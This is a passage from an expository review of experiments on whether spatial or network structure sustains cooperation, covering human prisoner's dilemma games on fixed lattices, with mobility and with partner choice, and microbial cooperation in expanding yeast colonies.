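The models so far rely on an assumed rule for how players change strategy. Experimenters can instead have real people play, pay them according to their scores and see whether clusters form. In most of these experiments, each participant occupies a place on a virtual network. In every round, participants either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them, and then see what each neighbour did and, usually, earned. In a control condition, the software reshuffles everyone's position before each round. If clusters keep cooperation going, people should cooperate more when they keep the same neighbours.

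### People on fixed lattices

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues recruited 400 biology students and divided them into groups of 16. Each group played for 25 rounds on a four-by-four grid with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. Players kept their positions in fifteen groups and were reshuffled every round in the other ten. The payoffs per game were T = 0.40, R = 0.30, P = 0.10 and S = 0 euros. This is the donation game with b = 0.30 and c = 0.10, plus 0.10 euros per game.

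Cooperation started at 70.0 per cent in the fixed groups and 70.6 per cent in the reshuffled ones, then fell in both, with no significant difference between them overall. Stable clusters did not appear. Of the 5,760 decisions in the fixed groups, only 45 came from a cooperator whose four neighbours had all cooperated, while 1,400 came from a defector whose neighbours had all defected. In 28 per cent of those 45 cases, the cooperator switched to defecting. If five adjacent cooperators each switched at that rate, all five would still be cooperating one round later about 19 per cent of the time.

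A grid of 16 players leaves little room for clusters. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, therefore put 169 students on a 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each, to match Nowak and May's simulations as closely as they could. A defector earned 10 cents from each cooperating neighbour, a cooperator earned 7, and nobody earned anything from a defector. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.43. At that value, a three-by-three block of cooperators grows in every direction under copy-the-best. When Grujić and colleagues simulated that rule on a lattice of the same size, cooperation either died out or ended close to 100 per cent, depending on the starting arrangement.

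More than half of the students cooperated at the start of the first part, which lasted 47 rounds, but cooperation dropped to a low, steady level after about 25 rounds. The software then reshuffled everyone for 60 rounds, and cooperation stayed at around 20 per cent. In the last part, the students had fixed places on a new lattice for 58 rounds. Cooperation started at 32 per cent and soon fell to about the same level as in the reshuffled part.

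The same students played all three parts, so cooperation may have started low in the reshuffled part because of what they had learned in the first. Traulsen and colleagues used different people for their control, and cooperation in that group began as high as in the fixed groups. Both experiments still ended with little or no benefit from fixed neighbours.

Grujić and colleagues also checked whether steady cooperators, people who cooperated more than two-thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did, sat next to each other. There were only three in the first part, and none were adjacent. In the last part there were nine, who had an average of 1.33 steady cooperators as neighbours, compared with 0.39 expected by chance. That is well outside the usual range of chance, but nine people are too few to say much about clustering. Most people who cooperated in the opening rounds were not steady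 cooperators, so the main obstacle to clusters seems to have been that people stopped cooperating, wherever they sat.

In 2012, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, using the same payoffs with 1,229 high-school students. They placed 625 on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an irregular network where players had between two and 16 neighbours. On both networks, cooperation began at around 60 per cent, dropped quickly to about 40 per cent and settled near 30 per cent over 51 rounds. It changed in almost the same way on both, although many models predict that irregular networks are especially good for cooperation.

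### Why clusters of people do not grow

People in these experiments responded to both their neighbours' last moves and their own. In the last part of the experiment by Grujić and colleagues, students who had just cooperated were more likely than not to cooperate again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated, and the chance rose with each further cooperating neighbour. Students who had just defected seldom cooperated next, and if anything did so slightly less often when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. It described 91 of the 169 students in the last part, while 69 others always or mostly defected.

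Under this pattern, a cluster can shrink but rarely grows. With copy-the-best, a defector on a straight border would switch to cooperating at these payoffs, because it scores 4.29 and the cooperator facing it scores 5. A moody conditional cooperator in the same place has just defected, so it will probably defect again regardless of the facing cooperator's score. Some cooperators on the border also start defecting in response to the defectors beside them, and few of them return to cooperating.

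*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) uses this observed behaviour to model a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. It finds the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' results fit this prediction. They also found moody conditional cooperation on both of their networks, and their participants' choices did not depend on how their earnings compared with their neighbours'.

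Grujić and colleagues interpret the behaviour as reciprocity, partly because it changed when neighbours were reshuffled. Students who had cooperated then no longer responded to cooperative neighbours by cooperating more. But Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the decisions of 400 players on four-by-four lattices and found that people revised their choices consistently whether or not the neighbours were fixed.

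A simpler explanation is that people learn from their own payoffs. In the model of *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, players tend to repeat a move if its payoff is as high as they hoped for and to abandon it otherwise. Having many cooperating neighbours gives a cooperator a high payoff and a defector an even higher one, so both tend to repeat their moves. This explains both halves of the moody pattern without players comparing scores, and the network again makes little difference to the result.

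It is less clear whether people ever copy successful neighbours. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, 62 per cent of choices were consistent with copy-the-best at the start, and the share rose later. In the experiment by Grujić and colleagues, the share was above 70 per cent, but the students had only two possible moves, so many choices fit the rule by chance. The rule fitted about as well when Grujić and colleagues randomly reassigned the students' recorded moves to other places on the lattice, and none of the students reported copying the best earner.

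*Do people imitate when making decisions?* tested this more directly by showing neighbours' payoffs to some groups and hiding them from others. Each group had 16 people on a four-by-four lattice and played for 50 rounds. People who could see the payoffs tended to imitate more successful neighbours, especially when the difference was large. But copying may not help cooperators much because, as Traulsen and colleagues observed, a cooperator usually saw a defector doing better, while a defector usually had only less successful cooperators to copy.

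### When the benefit is large enough for the number of neighbours

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues proposed that earlier experiments had failed because of their payoffs. Under death-birth copying, cooperation spreads on a large regular network only if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbors, k, and most of the earlier experiments did not meet this condition.

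To test the rule, researchers arranged people on a ring, linking each player to the nearest one, two or three players on either side. Cooperators gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points. In the laboratory, 109 people in sessions of about eight played 50 rounds, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when they were reshuffled. The difference was statistically significant in the second half of the sessions, but not by much (P = 0.039).

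Rand and colleagues then recruited 1,163 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, and tried every combination of two, four or six neighbours (k) with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. Each session had about 24 players and lasted 15 rounds. In the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, cooperation fell at first and then levelled off. In the other six, it kept falling, and a ratio equal to k was no better than a lower one. Cooperation also declined in the three favourable combinations when they reshuffled the players.

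They also measured assortment, r, in each round. When b/c exceeded k, r rose quickly and was clearly above zero (P < 0.001). Otherwise it was indistinguishable from zero (P = 0.461). Clusters of cooperators therefore formed among people under the conditions the theory predicted.

However, the cooperators did not clearly outscore the defectors. Defectors earned significantly more when b/c was k or less, and the gap was not significant when b/c was higher. On a regular network, the two strategies score the same in the donation game when r = c/b, so if the scores really were about level, r must have been near 1/4 when b/c was 4 and near 1/6 when b/c was 6.

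The rule b/c > k applies to large populations, but experimental groups are small, so the next table uses Taylor and colleagues' exact formula to give the threshold for each group's size. The weak game has no single b and c, so the table uses Rand and colleagues' equivalent ratio, (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S), in place of b/c.

| Experiment | Players per group | Neighbours | Threshold for b/c | Actual b/c or equivalent | Did cooperation last? |
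|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 7.0 | 3 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 8.7 | 5.7 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.7 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 6 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 or 6 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | Yes |

The online results pool the three favourable combinations. Some online sessions had fewer than 20 players, and four-neighbour groups that small would have fallen short of the exact threshold.

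The large lattice is the clear exception. Rand and colleagues object that the experiment was run only once, and that its high-school students may have experimented more than older participants. They mention another exception, an experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel with b/c = 5 and four neighbours. But its participants had to work out the payoffs, which probably made them experiment more as well.

A cooperator who experiments with defection can break up a cluster from the inside. Among the online players, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defecting 14.1 per cent of the time when b/c was k or less, and 5.1 per cent of the time when it was higher. At the lower rate, five such players would all still be cooperating a round later about 77 per cent of the time. Even this rate raises the theoretical threshold for b/c to 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four, but the experiment's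 ratios above k also exceeded these values. The switching rate itself seems to depend on the payoffs, which makes it harder to use the rule to predict behaviour.

The rule may also work for reasons unrelated to copying. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour receives b and loses kc, so it scores above zero exactly when b/c exceeds k. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may keep cooperating as long as they do no worse than they would if everyone defected. This can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation collapsed in both of the large experiments that used the weak game, where a cooperator never scores below zero and needs only one cooperating neighbour to score above it.

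Reshuffling neighbours doesn't isolate the effect of clustering, because it both breaks up clusters and prevents people from rewarding or punishing the same neighbours later. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in the unfavourable treatments even though people had fixed neighbours there too. This shows that repeated meetings are not enough to sustain cooperation, but clusters may not sustain it without them. The online results also might not last, since they cover only 15 rounds, and cooperation took about 25 to settle on the lattice of 169 students. The 50-round laboratory experiment is better evidence of whether cooperation lasts, but its participants had only two neighbours each.

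### Letting people move

*Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports an experiment in which 20 people at a time occupied an eight-by-eight grid, leaving more than two-thirds of the cells empty. In each round, they chose a strategy and could then move to an empty adjacent cell. They could see who was cooperating in the eight cells around them, but not what anyone else earned. The payoffs were T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, so b was again three times c.

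About 40 per cent of people cooperated at the start, and the share settled at around 20 per cent, much as on the fixed lattices. Small clusters formed when a few people near each other happened to cooperate at once. They lasted only a few rounds, because cooperators at the edges grew tired of being exploited and either moved away or started to defect.

Participants tried to improve their surroundings. Both cooperators and defectors moved less when they had more cooperating neighbours, and cooperators became more likely to leave when more than four neighbours defected. The average number of neighbours rose from 2.4 to about four as people gathered.

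The payoffs made this gathering less selective than in many models. A defector earned 2 points from a defecting neighbour and nothing from an empty cell, so defectors gained from having any neighbour. A cooperator earned nothing from either a defector or an empty cell. Moving away from a defector therefore raised a cooperator's score only if it found another cooperator, and it could not see beyond its immediate surroundings. In Helbing and Yu's model, by contrast, players could test the payoff at distant sites before moving.

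### Letting people choose their partners

Cooperation lasts longer when people can leave a defector without giving up their other partners. Sohn, Choi and Ahn (2012), in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, ran four sessions of 35 to 40 people, 150 in total. In each of 20 rounds, two participants played each other only if both had proposed a game. They could cooperate with some partners and defect against others. Mutual cooperation earned each partner 75 points, mutual defection earned 25, and cooperating with a defector earned nothing. Participants with more than one partner faced a penalty that rose steeply with each extra partner and was twice as high in two of the sessions.

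On average, 54 per cent of choices were cooperative in the first round. Over the first 19 rounds, the average was 60 per cent in the low-cost sessions and 76 per cent in the high-cost ones. In the slowest session, cooperation dropped from 50 to 37 per cent by round 4, then rose to 73 per cent in round 17.

Two people who had cooperated with each other played together again in the next round 96 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent if one of them had defected and 14 per cent if both had. Cooperators kept cooperative partners and dropped defectors, while defectors often left even cooperative partners to look for others to exploit. Sohn and colleagues found that links between cooperators and links between defectors were both more common than chance would produce, and that this tendency grew as the session went on.

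The cooperators formed one dense core with defectors loosely attached around it, whereas on a lattice cooperators form several separate clusters. Defectors earned more in the early rounds, but cooperators overtook them as they built up partnerships worth 75 points a round. Some early defectors later tried to cooperate, but had trouble joining the core because the cooperators already had enough partners.

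The rising percentages may overstate how many people became cooperative. They are percentages of choices, so a person with five partners counts five times. If 20 cooperators have five partners each and 20 defectors have two, 71 per cent of choices are cooperative although only half the people cooperate. Sohn and colleagues found that people's behaviour changed little from one round to the next, so some of the increase probably came from cooperators playing more games.

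Cooperation fell to 21 per cent in what everyone knew was the final round. Many people had evidently been cooperating to keep their partners. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) asked whether such self-interest is enough to sustain cooperation. They used a questionnaire to classify people as prosocial (caring about others' payoffs) or egoist. An average of about four weeks later, 360 of them played in networks of 12, some with only one type and others with six of each. Every group played 12 rounds with fixed links and 12 in which people could drop partners.

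Everyone began with three partners and chose separately whether to cooperate with each one. The payoffs were 7, 4, 1 and −1. Anyone who dropped a partner got a new one at random, with no information about how that person had behaved. The dropped partner did not get a replacement.

Being able to drop partners multiplied the odds that prosocial people would cooperate by about 2.7, compared with fixed links. For egoists, the estimated effect was about two-thirds as large on the log-odds scale and not significantly different from zero. Melamed and colleagues conclude that changing links promote cooperation only among prosocial people. The evidence for an effect on prosocial people is good, but the nonsignificant positive estimate for egoists doesn't show that they fail to respond.

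People dropped 41 per cent of partners who defected and 15 per cent of those who cooperated. In the mixed groups, this brought prosocial people together even though nobody chose their new partners. By the end, prosocial people had gained an average of 0.48 partners and egoists had lost an average of 0.36. Prosocial people earned more than they had with fixed links, while egoists' earnings did not rise significantly.

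Even groups made up entirely of prosocial people did much worse with fixed links. One person might defect out of caution, a neighbour would defect in return, and the two could get stuck in a cycle of defection. These cycles were 75 per cent less likely when people could change partners. Grouping prosocial people together was therefore not enough unless they also trusted one another.

### Yeast cells that cannot change strategy

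Yeast cells inherit their strategy, so experiments with them avoid the complications of reciprocity and mood. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) used yeast that release a sucrose-digesting enzyme as cooperators and yeast without the gene for it as defectors. The enzyme works outside the cell, so neighbouring cells can use the sugars it produces.

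In some growing conditions, cooperators have an advantage when they are rare, which would make the game easier for them than a prisoner's dilemma. Van Dyken and colleagues avoided this with a richer medium in which defectors could grow alone, though more slowly than cooperators grown alone. They also added a drug that slowed the growth of cooperators but not of defectors, which had a resistance gene. By changing the dose, they could set the growth disadvantage of cooperating.

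In shaken liquid, where the cells mixed constantly, cooperators declined at every dose tested. Van Dyken and colleagues also put a droplet of mixed cells on a solid surface and let it grow outward into a colony for a week. Cooperators declined at first, as in the liquid, but then became more common as the colony expanded, even when they made up only 1 per cent of the cells at the start.

Colour markers showed that chance soon leaves each stretch of a colony's edge with just one strain, because only the few cells at the edge leave descendants on new ground. As the colony grows, these stretches become wedge-shaped sectors. Because their cells share the digested sugar, cooperator sectors advance faster and spread sideways in front of defector sectors.

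The difference in speed follows from a standard formula in which a front's speed is proportional to the square root of its growth rate. With a basic growth rate of 1, a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, cooperators at the front grow at 1.4 and advance about 18 per cent faster than defectors. Defectors can still invade from behind, because they grow faster than cooperators where the two mix, but their invasion moves at only about 27 per cent of the speed of the cooperators' front, so they fall further behind.

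To check that cooperators won because of the shared sugar, Van Dyken and colleagues grew the two strains on glucose, which neither needs to digest. Sectors formed again, but the cooperators declined when the drug was present, so clustering alone did not make them spread.

Simulations suggested that the sectors also have to compete side by side. In simulated populations that could expand only along a single line, cooperators took over the front no more often than expected by chance from their starting share. They took over much more often in populations that could expand across a surface, where a productive group can take ground that its neighbours would otherwise have reached.

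This gives cooperators an advantage they lack on a full lattice, where a helped neighbour's offspring must displace a nearby individual. At the edge of a colony, offspring can spread onto empty ground, so a cooperator sector expands faster than a defector sector whenever b exceeds c. But cooperators must first take over a stretch of the edge by chance, and selection within mixed groups works against them until they do.

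Spatial structure also helps cooperators among other microbes. In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) found that cooperators in an expanding population could outrun an invading wave of defectors. In *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) compared *E. coli* bacteria in well-mixed flasks and in tiny structured habitats. The structured habitats stabilised the coexistence of cooperators and cheats.

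The cooperating yeast have an advantage only while their colonies keep growing. Defectors still multiplied in the interior of the colonies, and the cooperators' faster front stops advancing once a colony runs out of room. Van Dyken and colleagues suggest that cooperation may need repeated cycles of expansion and contraction to remain favored in this way.
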